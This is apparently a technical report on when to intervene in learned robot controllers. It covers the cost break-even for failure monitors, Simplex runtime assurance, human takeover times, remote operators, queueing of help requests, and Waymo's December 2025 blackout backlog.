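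OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 attempts at tasks with deliberately altered conditions. Only 14 of the 66 failures could still be recovered at some point by continuing, and their median horizon was step 44 of a possible 220. When the scripted recovery was also available, 34 were recoverable, with a median horizon of step 64. Whether a failing attempt can be recovered therefore depends on which responses are available. The remaining 32 failures had no qualifying checkpoint, even early on, probably because the controller could not handle that version of the task rather than because something went wrong at a particular moment.

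A recovery routine can also do harm. When the researchers added stronger random noise to the arm's movements, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable at some point by letting the controller continue, but only 43 by running the routine. Developers therefore have to test a recovery routine with the controller it is meant to help.

When there was both an alarm and a horizon for continuing, the alarm usually came after the horizon. Part of the reason is that the horizon often comes very early. With OpenVLA-OFT, even an alarm at a random moment would be late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures.

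*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar deadline on a real robot for one response, an emergency stop. A UR5 arm carried a box on a flat tray at top speed, and a movement failed if the box fell off. The researchers repeated each failing movement with the stop at different times, halving the search interval after each trial, until they found the last moment at which stopping kept the box on the tray. They trained and tested a monitor on 254 movements labelled this way. About 94 per cent of its alarms were correct and early enough, and it missed fewer than 2 per cent of the failures. The labelling is laborious because somebody has to put the box back after every drop.

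### The break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm that comes before the horizon may still not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure costs in resets, where a reset ends the attempt and starts a new one. They assume that a typical successful attempt of 97 steps costs a tenth as much as a reset. The monitor in their worked example tracks the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between checks. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT are as follows.

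| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of attempts that fail | *p* | 0.1372 |
| Share of failures that set off an alarm | *d* | 0.879 |
| Cost of one step, in resets | *c* | 0.1/97 |
| Length of a failed attempt, in steps | *Tf* | 220 |
| Average step of a correct alarm | *td* | 133 |
| Average step of a false alarm | *tfa* | 61.9 |
| Average length of the falsely stopped attempts if left alone | *Ts* | 116 |
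| Average cost of completing a task from a fresh start without a monitor | *C* | 0.2972 |

A failed attempt needs a reset whether the monitor or the time limit stops it, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining time, *c*(*Tf* − *td*), or about 0.09 of a reset.

A false alarm loses about 14 times what a correct alarm saves. The robot has to reset, at a cost of 1, and complete the task from a fresh start, at an average cost of *C*, but it saves the time that the interrupted attempt would still have taken. The cost of the reset minus this saving is *D0* = 1 + *c*(*tfa* − *Ts*) = 0.944, so the total cost of a false alarm is *D0* + *C* = 1.241 resets.

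Over many attempts, a share *p* × *d* brings correct alarms. If the false-alarm rate is *f*, a share (1 − *p*) × *f* brings false ones. The monitor breaks even when savings equal costs:

*p* × *d* × *c* × (*Tf* − *td*) = (1 − *p*) × *f* × (*D0* + *C*)

Solving for *f* gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

*f\** = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *d* × *c* × (*Tf* − *td*) / (*D0* + *C*)

With the values in the table, this is 0.159 × 0.0788 / 1.241 = 0.0101, or 1.01 per cent. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, although the researchers had chosen its threshold to give 5 per cent on earlier data. In 1,000 attempts, its correct alarms save about 11 resets and its false alarms add about 78. About 800 of those attempts end in a completed task, so the monitor adds a net 0.0835 or so of a reset per completed task. The researchers got the same figure by totalling the resets saved and added in each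 attempt, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 0.14.

Better detection would not help much under these assumptions. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would break even only if it raised false alarms on no more than about 3 per cent of good attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, and just over 2 per cent with π0.5. The 5 per cent target that developers often use in conformal calibration would be too high for both. A 1 per cent target needs at least 99 successful calibration attempts, compared with 19 for a 5 per cent target. It also raises the alarm threshold, so the monitor would miss more failures and catch others later, which lowers the break-even rate further. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost directly, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test data.

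The other monitors did no better with these two controllers. A classifier modelled on the one in *SAFE* ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate on new tasks was 26.5 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent, and its cost was half a reset per task. The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons across five common measures of detection and timing, but none of them beat never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons of cost.

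These results are limited because all the attempts were simulated and every failure was a robot running out of time. Elapsed time is a good detector of such failures, since most successful attempts finish long before the time limit. A rule that stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168 was worse than never intervening by only 0.004 of a reset per task, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

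The costs are also assumed, not measured in a workplace, but the monitor still lost when the researchers varied the cost of a typical successful attempt from 0.05 to 0.5 of a reset. Their model treats each restart as a new task of average difficulty, although a robot that was about to succeed would probably succeed on the next try. Even if it always did, the break-even rate would rise only to about 1.2 per cent.

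### Adding the cost of damage

Running out of time is one of the mildest ways a robot can fail. In the warehouse cell, a failing arm might crush a pack or drag the bin off the table. The cost model in *RESCUE* has no term for damage. The calculation below adds one, and its result does not come from the paper. Suppose every failure that nobody stops adds damage equivalent to *D* resets, and every correct alarm comes early enough to prevent that damage.

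1. A correct alarm now saves 0.0897 + *D* instead of 0.0897.
2. A false alarm costs more too, because the fresh start may itself end in damage. The expected number of failures before a success is *p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.159, so a false alarm costs 1.241 + 0.159*D*.
3. Correct alarms occur in a share 0.1372 × 0.879 = 0.1206 of attempts, and false alarms in a share 0.8628 × 0.0725 = 0.0626. The monitor breaks even when 0.1206 × (0.0897 + *D*) = 0.0626 × (1.241 + 0.159*D*).
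4. Multiplying out gives 0.0108 + 0.1206*D* = 0.0777 + 0.0099*D*, so *D* = 0.0669/0.1107, or about 0.6.

So this monitor clearly wastes time when failures are harmless, but it breaks even once the average unstopped failure does damage equivalent to 0.6 of a reset. If a successful pick takes 10 seconds, a reset is equivalent to 100 seconds of the robot's time, and the break-even damage to about a minute. A crushed pack or a spilled bin would often be a greater loss than that.

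However, it is optimistic to assume that alarms come in time. This monitor's correct alarms came at step 133 on average, by which time a bag might already be on the floor. If only half of them came early enough to prevent the damage, the break-even value would rise to about 1.3 resets.

### Frequent failures and cheap responses

Intervention is also more likely to be worthwhile when failures are common, because there are more failures to stop and fewer good attempts to spoil. If the controller failed in half of its attempts and the other timings stayed the same, the break-even false-alarm rate would be about 3.5 per cent. With a failure rate of 5 per cent, like that of a reasonably good picking arm, it would be about 0.4 per cent, or one false alarm in 270 good picks. The simulation results are consistent with this. The *SAFE*-style classifier saved money in three of six tests with weakened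 controllers, and it saved the most where 34 per cent of attempts failed.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found the same pattern in software agents. They trained a critic, a small language model that predicts from the steps so far whether an agent will fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the critic predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On a set of questions that require several facts to answer, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64 to 38 per cent and left another's unchanged at 70 per cent.

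The researchers explain the difference with two effects. An intervention rescues a share *r* of the attempts that would have failed and ruins a share *h* of those that would have succeeded. If a share *p* of attempts would fail without it, the success rate changes by *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *h*, so the intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *h*/(*r* + *h*).

They suggest estimating these shares in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the intervention rescued about 12 per cent of failing attempts and ruined about 56 per cent of successful ones, so it would help only an agent that failed more than 82 per cent of the time. The agent failed 89 per cent of the time, so the pilot predicted a benefit, and adding warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points on the full set of 202 tasks. However, the pilot included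 so few successful attempts that its estimate of the share ruined is very rough.

On the question-answering tasks, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already taking the right approach. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend allowing no interventions that early. Developers would have to check whether the same holds for their robot, because there is no time for a waiting period when a bag is falling.

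Reducing the cost of the response can help more than improving the monitor's accuracy. In *RESCUE*, using the scripted recovery instead of a reset after an alarm cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13 with the same monitors. This still did not show a saving with the two main controllers, but a response can cost much less than 20 or 30 steps of freezing and backing off.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) responds to an alarm by having the controller rewrite the rest of the current action chunk, which takes about 0.3 seconds, while the robot keeps moving. The monitor raises an alarm when the camera images no longer match what the planned movements should have produced, and a bigger mismatch allows a bigger change of plan. In simulated household tasks with deliberate disturbances, the rewrite rescued 16.9 per cent of attempts and ruined 2.8 per cent. On attempts without added disturbances,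 it raised the success rate from 61.4 to 68.9 per cent. The false-alarm rate was about 5 per cent, which would have been very harmful if every alarm had caused a reset.

Slowing down is another response that causes little disruption. Shangguan and colleagues let their tray-carrying arm reduce its speed in proportion to the predicted risk. In one example, the box would have fallen off 0.86 seconds into a 1.2-second movement. With the speed control, the arm completed the movement in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. A false alarm here delays the arm by a fraction of a second, although a single example is little evidence of how often slowing down is enough.

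The arms in the warehouse cell could therefore have a different threshold for each response. If a false alarm does a tenth as much harm with one response as with another, and a correct alarm prevents the same amount of harm, the first response is still worthwhile with ten times as many false alarms. An arm might slow down on weak evidence of a problem, replan on stronger evidence, and stop for a reset only when the evidence is very strong or the possible damage is severe. This comparison leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms on the operators' trust.

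Calling a person is usually among the more burdensome responses to an alarm, and it helps only if the person can improve the situation. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, account for this in an alert rule trained on data from simulated missions. The rule predicts how much progress a robot will make alone and how much it will make after a person steps in. It tends to trigger a request for help when the first prediction is low and the second is high.

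Twenty people tested the rule while supervising Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check the labels on objects the robot had detected. Each person did one ten-minute session with the learned rule, one without alerts, and one with a simple rule that raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned rule raised fewer alerts than the simple rule, averaging 10.7 per session compared with 17.0, and a larger share of them led to a useful intervention (63 per cent compared with 47 per cent). The robot also explored more with the learned rule (678 square metres compared with 596), and participants reported the lowest workload with it.

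The study tested the idea on a real robot with real operators, most of them novices. Spot's navigation software was conventional, however, so the study does not show how well such a rule would work with a learned controller. In the accompanying simulations, the benefit of an alert depended on who answered it. In the ten seconds after an alert from the learned rule, the robot explored an average of 15 square metres with help modelled on experts and 12 with help modelled on novices.

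## Choosing who intervenes and handing over control

Six candidates could respond to an alarm in the warehouse cell. The fastest is a protective stop, which takes a fraction of a second but leaves the pick unfinished. A remote operator can tell an arm which of two tangled bags to take, but only the co-worker can peel a strip of film off its gripper. The response times in the table are invented, and each runs from the alarm until the candidate's response takes effect. Anyone running a real cell would have to measure these times, and should plan with the 95th percentile because an average hides late responses.

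| Candidate | Response time | Can do | Cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic fallback (protective stop) | 0.3 seconds | Prevent most further damage | Finish the pick |
| Another controller | 3 seconds | Back off with a simple movement, or replan with a larger model | Repair a physical fault |
| Remote operator who advises | 30 seconds | Choose an item or approve a plan | Help an arm that cannot carry out the advice |
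| Co-worker on site | 45 seconds | Clear jams, clean or inspect the gripper | Attend to two arms at once |
| Remote operator who drives | 60 seconds | Steer the arm through an unusual situation | React quickly over a slow connection |
| Manager | 10 minutes | Move orders, take an arm out of service, call a mechanic | Save a single pick |

### Comparing response times with the time left

The choice between them can follow a simple rule:

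1. Estimate how much time is left before harm occurs if the controller carries on.
2. Rule out every candidate whose response time, plus a safety margin, is longer than that.
3. Among the rest, choose the candidate with the best balance between its chance of solving the problem and the cost of using it.
4. If none of them can solve the problem, use one that can make the situation safe. Then estimate the time left again and return to step 2.

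Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) propose a similar margin for cars that hand control back to their drivers. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, they define the time a car should allow as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the suggested buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Step 3 also has precedents in existing strategies for transferring control, which, according to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), weigh the quality of a decision against delays and coordination overhead.

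In the first case, arm 4 has closed its gripper on the rim of the bin and is dragging the bin towards the edge of the table. The bin will fall in 1.5 seconds, so only the protective stop is fast enough. Once the arm has stopped, the next harm is that a packing line will run out of items in ten minutes, which leaves the co-worker plenty of time to free the bin.

In the second case, arm 5 has paused over two overlapping bags. The lorry for its order leaves in three minutes, and missing it would be equivalent to losing ten minutes of the arm's time. The manager is too slow and a stop would achieve nothing, but the other four candidates can respond in time. The table compares them using invented chances of success, with losses and gains in minutes of the arm's time.

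| Response | Chance of success | Average cost | Expected net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replanning with a larger model | 40% | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Advice from a remote operator | 90% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Help from the co-worker | 95% | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Driving by a remote operator | 95% | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Replanning, then advice if that fails | 94% | 0.7 | 8.7 |

Advice from the operator is the best single response, although having the operator drive the robot succeeds slightly more often. Trying replanning first is better still, because it takes only three seconds and often makes calling the operator unnecessary. This assumes that a failed replanning attempt does no damage and doesn't change the operator's chance of success.

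In the third case, the success rate of arm 11 has fallen from 95 to 90 per cent. At 200 picks an hour, that means ten extra drops an hour, or about two in the time the manager takes to respond. A protective stop would prevent those drops but would also lose about 180 good picks an hour. Remote operators could rescue some of the picks, but they would have to keep doing so until somebody replaced the worn gripper pad. The manager is therefore the right choice, even though the manager takes longest to respond.

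Estimating the time left is the hardest part of the rule. *RESCUE* finds such a deadline, the recoverability horizon, by replaying each attempt many times in simulation, but a monitor on a real arm usually gives only a probability of failure. When the deadline is unclear and stopping would cause little disruption, it makes sense to stop first.

Some cars request a takeover too late for the driver to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes. On average, one car's takeover request came 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. Drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, so they were the wrong choice to intervene.

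### Runtime assurance

Engineers can prove much more about a simple controller than about a large learned one. Runtime assurance therefore lets the learned controller run only while a simple, verified controller could still take over safely. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

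Unlike the failure detectors described earlier, this monitor checks whether the robot is still in a state from which the safe controller is guaranteed to bring it to safety. Control engineers call the set of such states the safe controller's region of attraction. Control must switch to the safe controller before the robot leaves that region, because the proof does not apply outside it.

Suppose an arm's hand moves at 1 metre per second towards the edge of its permitted area. The monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, and the brakes slow the hand by 5 metres per second every second. The hand can travel 5 centimetres before the next check and another 10 while braking, so the monitor has to switch to braking at least 15 centimetres before the edge. If a heavy pack halves the braking, the distance rises to 25 centimetres. If an engineer verifies only the heaviest case, the monitor has to use 25 centimetres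 for every pack, and the arm stops 10 centimetres earlier than necessary with a light one.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, address this problem for mobile robots that follow a path. Their system calculates the safe region for the current conditions and can choose between several safe controllers, which gives the high-performance controller more room to operate. The system kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when the high-performance controller was trained by imitation. Other designs try to avoid unnecessary switches by sharing information between controllers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the safe controller sends some information to the complex one. The paper extends this cooperation to perception, the software that interprets the sensors.

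Unlike the learned controller, the safe controller does not have to be able to do the job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. In the warehouse cell, a safe controller might only lower the item and retract the arm, and a person or another controller would have to finish the order. Runtime assurance also prevents only the harms that engineers have written into its limits. It would not stop an arm from gently putting the wrong item in a box, because the arm stays inside the safe region.

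The main attraction of runtime assurance for learned controllers is that developers could update the controllers without repeating the safety proof, which covers only the monitor and the safe controller. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), this holds only under certain conditions, which a widely used certification method violates. Developers could lose the benefit simply by tuning the monitor on situations that the old controller reached, since an updated controller may reach others.

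### Delegation software

A Simplex monitor switches to a controller that engineers chose in advance, whereas delegation software has to learn which person or controller is better in each situation. *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) describes an early version that makes this choice at every step in a simple grid world. Constant reassignment would be impractical for people, so the same researchers proposed a system that steps in only when something goes wrong.

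*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) tests that later system on simulated driving. One driver keeps control until the car violates a constraint, for example by exceeding the speed limit or coming too close to another vehicle. The software then chooses who drives next, and it can keep the same driver if the alternative looks worse. It receives information about the situation only at the start, at each violation and at the end, so it needs no access to the drivers' reasoning.

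The software learns these choices by reinforcement learning. It tries different choices over many simulated trips and comes to prefer those that earn a high reward. A trip earns 1 point if the car reaches its goal, minus a penalty of at most 1 for violations. The penalty gives speeding a weight of 5, coming too close 20 and a collision 75. The software therefore learns to favour drivers who finish the trip and rarely trigger another intervention.

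The test used a two-dimensional simulation of a junction without traffic lights. Two other cars crossed the junction and mostly did not try to avoid the team's car. The "human" and "AI" drivers followed similar programmed rules but had different visual weaknesses. In one team, the human driver saw poorly at night outside the headlight beam, and the AI driver tended to miss cars of a certain colour.

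With that team, letting the software choose the driver raised the success rate by over 175 per cent on left turns and over 54 per cent on right turns, compared with the better driver alone. The paper's abstract gives the best result as about 187 per cent of the best solo performance, but in the detailed results 187 per cent is the gain over choosing drivers at random. A gain of 175 per cent means 2.75 times as many successes, so the better driver alone must have completed fewer than 37 per cent of those left turns, which left a lot of room for improvement. The two drivers' errors also rarely coincided. When one driver made no errors, the software learned to prefer that driver.

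The simulated humans cannot show whether such software would work with people, because they take over the moment the software selects them and never lose track of the situation, get tired or refuse. In one large analysis cited by Liang and colleagues, real drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over. At the simulation's top speed of 9.5 metres per second, a car covers about 26 metres in that time, while the drivers' minimum safe distance was 10 metres. A trigger that waits for a violation would therefore often leave a person too little time. Fuchs and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work. In a follow-up, *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024), Fuchs, Passarella and Conti returned to grid worlds and found that the learned choices were close to the best possible, but all the team members were again programs.

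More recently, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future cost of human and robot control, accounting for a cost for each switch and the chance that the person will override the robot. The person can take control without the robot's agreement, but control returns to the robot only if both agree. *Flip-Team* (2026) derives exact formulas for such decisions in linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, and tests them only on such systems. A gripper suddenly losing hold of a bag is far from linear, so these formulas are useful for thinking about override and switching costs, but not as a controller for the warehouse cell.

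### Experienced and inexperienced operators

A candidate's value also depends on their experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this at CSIRO, the Australian research agency, in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They recruited 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experts. Each participant watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation from the intervention to see how much more of the tunnels the robot explored.

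Novices stepped in earlier than the other groups, typically when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experts gave it more time to free itself. The robot explored more than it did alone after experts or intermediates intervened, but novices' interventions did not significantly increase exploration. Many novices also pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction, such as into a narrow tunnel where it would get stuck. In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with human help, because its mistake came late and few people noticed it.

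The novices' confidence did not reflect this. They rated it at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for intermediates, although only 19 people answered the question. Asking operators how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to decide whose judgement to trust.

The study is small, and its statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Participants could also intervene only once, so they couldn't correct a bad decision. Even so, the results suggest giving new operators requests with clear options and leaving open-ended problems to experienced ones. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to decide when to step in. If a robot often recovers unaided and waiting is safe, a short delay before anyone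 may intervene could also prevent some needless interventions.

### Advice and remote driving

Robotaxi companies provide the best public evidence on how remote operators work. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless cars or lorries about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's staff can only advise its lorries, which follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely. The other companies also described advice as the normal form of help. An operator might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, while the vehicle's software continues to steer and brake.

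In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes. According to Tesla's letter in the same collection, its operators may do this only as a last resort, to move a vehicle out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10. Waymo told the senator that it has no remote drivers, though it has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. It had never used this tool outside training.

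In their answers, the companies also reported how long signals take to travel between vehicle and operator. The figures below are one-way delays in milliseconds, and a dash means there is no published figure. They come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, and, for Waymo, also from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
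| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, operators in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 | – |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

The figures are not strictly comparable because some are medians and others are averages or typical ranges. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar limit for advice.

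A remote driver sees the picture late, and the command takes more time to travel back. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 miles per hour moves about 1.3 metres between an event and the car's response, even if the driver reacts instantly. A robot hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel 30 centimetres, enough to crush a pack. At a tenth of that speed it would travel 3 centimetres, so a remote operator should drive an arm slowly. A warehouse with operators in the next building may have much shorter delays than a robotaxi fleet on a mobile network, but its engineers should still measure the whole loop, including the delay from the camera and screen.

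Transmission delay matters much less for advice, because the person takes far longer to answer than the signal takes to travel. Waymo's letter says that the average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds", and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. The car can also reject advice that no longer fits the situation.

That safeguard fails if the vehicle does not detect bad advice, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. The problem could be worse in a picking arm, because the learned controller that needs the advice may be unable to assess it reliably. A separate check, such as the monitor in a Simplex system, should therefore enforce limits on force, speed and position, whether commands come from a person or the controller.

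### The time people need to regain awareness

Human-factors researchers use the term "out of the loop" for the loss of awareness that Bainbridge described. Most experiments on recovering from it involve drivers whose cars signal them to take over. Liang and colleagues found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Within studies, most people respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so a deadline based on the average would leave too little time for many people.

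These times understate how long a handover takes, because the review counts a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate action, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. That action does not prove that the driver understands the situation. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured two stages in 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle, though regaining control took up to 21.2 seconds. The two averages add up to about 7 seconds, a common time limit in takeover experiments. One study in the review found that drivers given that limit still had low awareness of their situation.

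*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers never completed the second stage. They pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. The paper also cites researchers who concluded that regaining stable control was almost impossible in some situations and recommended stopping the car automatically without asking the driver.

Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve when drivers have more than the minimum time to take over, but get worse when the request comes far too early, partly because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

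These figures may not apply to a warehouse. The drivers sat in the only vehicle they had to think about, while a remote operator may have just been helping a different arm and has to understand the new scene from a few camera views, which probably takes longer. But the arm can usually stop and wait for the operator.

### A handover step by step

A handover in the warehouse cell could use that advantage as follows.

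1. Safe state. The arm stops, or sets down its item if holding it would be risky, before anyone receives a request. Motional's cars likewise come to a safe stop before asking for help with an unusual situation.
2. Alert. The software sends the request to one available person with the right skills, together with a deadline. Waymo matches each request with an operator certified for that type of problem. If nobody accepts in time, the arm stays where it is and the request goes to the next suitable candidate.
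3. Context. The operator sees what the arm was trying to do, a short recording of what went wrong, the current camera views and any plan the software proposes. For arm 7, a recording of three failed grasps and a close view of the gripper would reveal the strip of film much sooner than a single image of the bin.
4. Acceptance. The operator confirms that they have understood the problem and are taking responsibility. Opening the camera view should not count, just as pressing the brake does not prove that a driver is ready.
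5. Control. The operator gives advice or drives the arm, and the software blocks commands from everyone else except a stop. Every screen and a light on the arm show who has control. Before allowing direct control, the software checks the connection and the state of the machine, as Tesla's does. If the connection fails, the arm stops again.
6. Return. The operator hands the arm back, and the software accepts only if the arm is in a state that the controller can handle. If the co-worker has been clearing a jam, the arm must not move until the co-worker confirms that they are clear of it.

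Under Motional's procedure, if this sequence fails to solve the problem, the car stays in its safe state and the company may send someone to it. In the warehouse cell, the remote operator would call the co-worker, and the handover would start again from the alert, with the operator's findings added to the context.

Successful handovers also need follow-up. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a project in which one incident makes further incidents more likely for a while. In its simulations, human control gave the best and steadiest results at the highest running cost, automation gave the worst and least steady results at the lowest running cost, and a learned rule for switching fell in between. The rule sets how long a person stays in charge based partly on recent incidents. The model does not describe robots, but the same pattern is plausible in a picking cell, where a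 shrink-wrapped pack that has just given the arm trouble may have more like it underneath. The operator could therefore watch the next few picks before taking another request.

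## Sharing a few operators among many robots

The handover above works only if an operator is free to take the request. One operator per arm would guarantee that but would cost too much, so companies share a few operators among many robots. An arm may then have to wait, and the wait depends mainly on how often the robots send requests and how long each one takes to handle.

### How many robots one person can serve

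The load is the number of operators the requests would keep fully busy. It equals the number of robots times the requests each one makes per hour times the hours each request takes. Suppose each of the twelve arms in the warehouse cell requests help four times an hour, and each request takes 90 seconds. The 48 requests take 72 minutes of work every hour, so the load is 1.2. One operator could not keep up, while two would be busy 60 per cent of the time on average.

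Four requests an hour is a low rate. If an arm makes 200 picks an hour and 95 per cent succeed, a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise nine or ten false alarms an hour. The example therefore assumes that the arms handle most alarms themselves, by slowing down or replanning.

Two operators who are busy 60 per cent of the time will still keep some arms waiting, because requests sometimes bunch together. The standard queueing model, which mathematicians call M/M/c, estimates the wait under these assumptions:

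- Requests arrive independently of each other, at a constant average rate.
- Handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than average and a few are several times longer.
- Any operator can answer any request. Operators take requests in order of arrival, and no request lapses.

In the model, the chance that an arm has to wait depends on the load *a* and the number of operators *c*. With two operators, it is *B*/(1 + *a* + *B*), where *B* = (*a*²/2) × 2/(2 − *a*). Here *a* is 1.2, so *B* is 0.72 × 2.5 = 1.8 and the chance is 1.8/4.0 = 0.45. The mean wait over all requests is this chance times the handling time, divided by *c* − *a*. That is 0.45 × 90/0.8, or about 51 seconds.

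About one request in twenty waits much longer, over four minutes. Arm 5 needed advice within three minutes to catch its lorry. Giving the advice takes 30 seconds, so Arm 5 would miss the lorry if its request waited more than two and a half minutes, which would happen about one time in eight.

The wait rises steeply as operators get busier. If each request took 120 seconds instead of 90 because the operator needed longer to understand the scene, the load would be 1.6 and the mean wait about 213 seconds, four times as long as before. Measured handling times should therefore include the time operators spend switching between arms and writing notes.

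The wait for help also depends on the size of the team, not only on the ratio of robots to operators. Operators are busy 60 per cent of the time whether one handles six arms or two share twelve, but the mean wait is 135 seconds with one operator and 51 seconds with two. When two operators share all the arms, one can help while the other deals with a long request.

For a group as small as twelve arms, the standard model is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many arms are waiting, but a stopped arm cannot send another request. The table compares it with a corrected version in which each arm sends four requests per hour of running time.

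| Operators | Mean wait, standard model | Mean wait, corrected | Arms stopped on average, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Grows without limit | 237 seconds | 3.2 |
| 2 | 51 seconds | 23 seconds | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 seconds | 3 seconds | 1.1 |

The last column includes arms that an operator is helping. A second operator returns nearly two arms to work, which is worth the extra wages if an hour of an operator's time costs less than about 1.9 hours of an arm's time. A third operator returns only a fifth of an arm, so adding one needs another justification, such as requests that cannot wait.

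### When all the arms ask at once

The assumption that requests are independent fails when one cause affects every robot. Suppose a lighting fault above the cell makes all twelve arms request help at once. Two operators who spend exactly 90 seconds on each request can help two arms at a time, so the last two arms wait five rounds, or 450 seconds, for help to begin. In the standard model, fewer than one request in 100 waits that long.

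If the lighting stays faulty, each arm may ask for help again on its next pick. Two operators can answer 80 requests an hour, which would limit the cell to about 80 picks an hour instead of 2,400. More staff can't solve this problem, since even six operators would manage only 240. But the software could group the twelve requests that show the same dark camera image, because they probably have one cause, and send them to an operator as a single request. The operator would then ask someone to repair the light.

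### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and a spike in requests from Waymo's robotaxis left its remote operators with a backlog. Waymo designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks an operator to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

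After a public hearing on 2 March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes as a result, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders, who needed the company's help to clear the streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service and sent the cars back to their depots in waves.

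Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service. When the fleet was small and traffic lights were only occasionally broken, the requests took an operator a few seconds now and then. During the blackout, hundreds of cars reached one dark junction after another, and the requests became a hazard.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith speculated that poor methods for sorting, queueing and reassigning requests could compound delays beyond what a shortage of operators alone would cause. Waymo confirmed the backlog, but its account does not show how well the company managed it. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have needed to free one particular car before the rest could move.

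A car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for an answer also hasn't reached a safe state. Similarly, a picking arm that freezes above a shared conveyor belt can hold up neighbouring robots.

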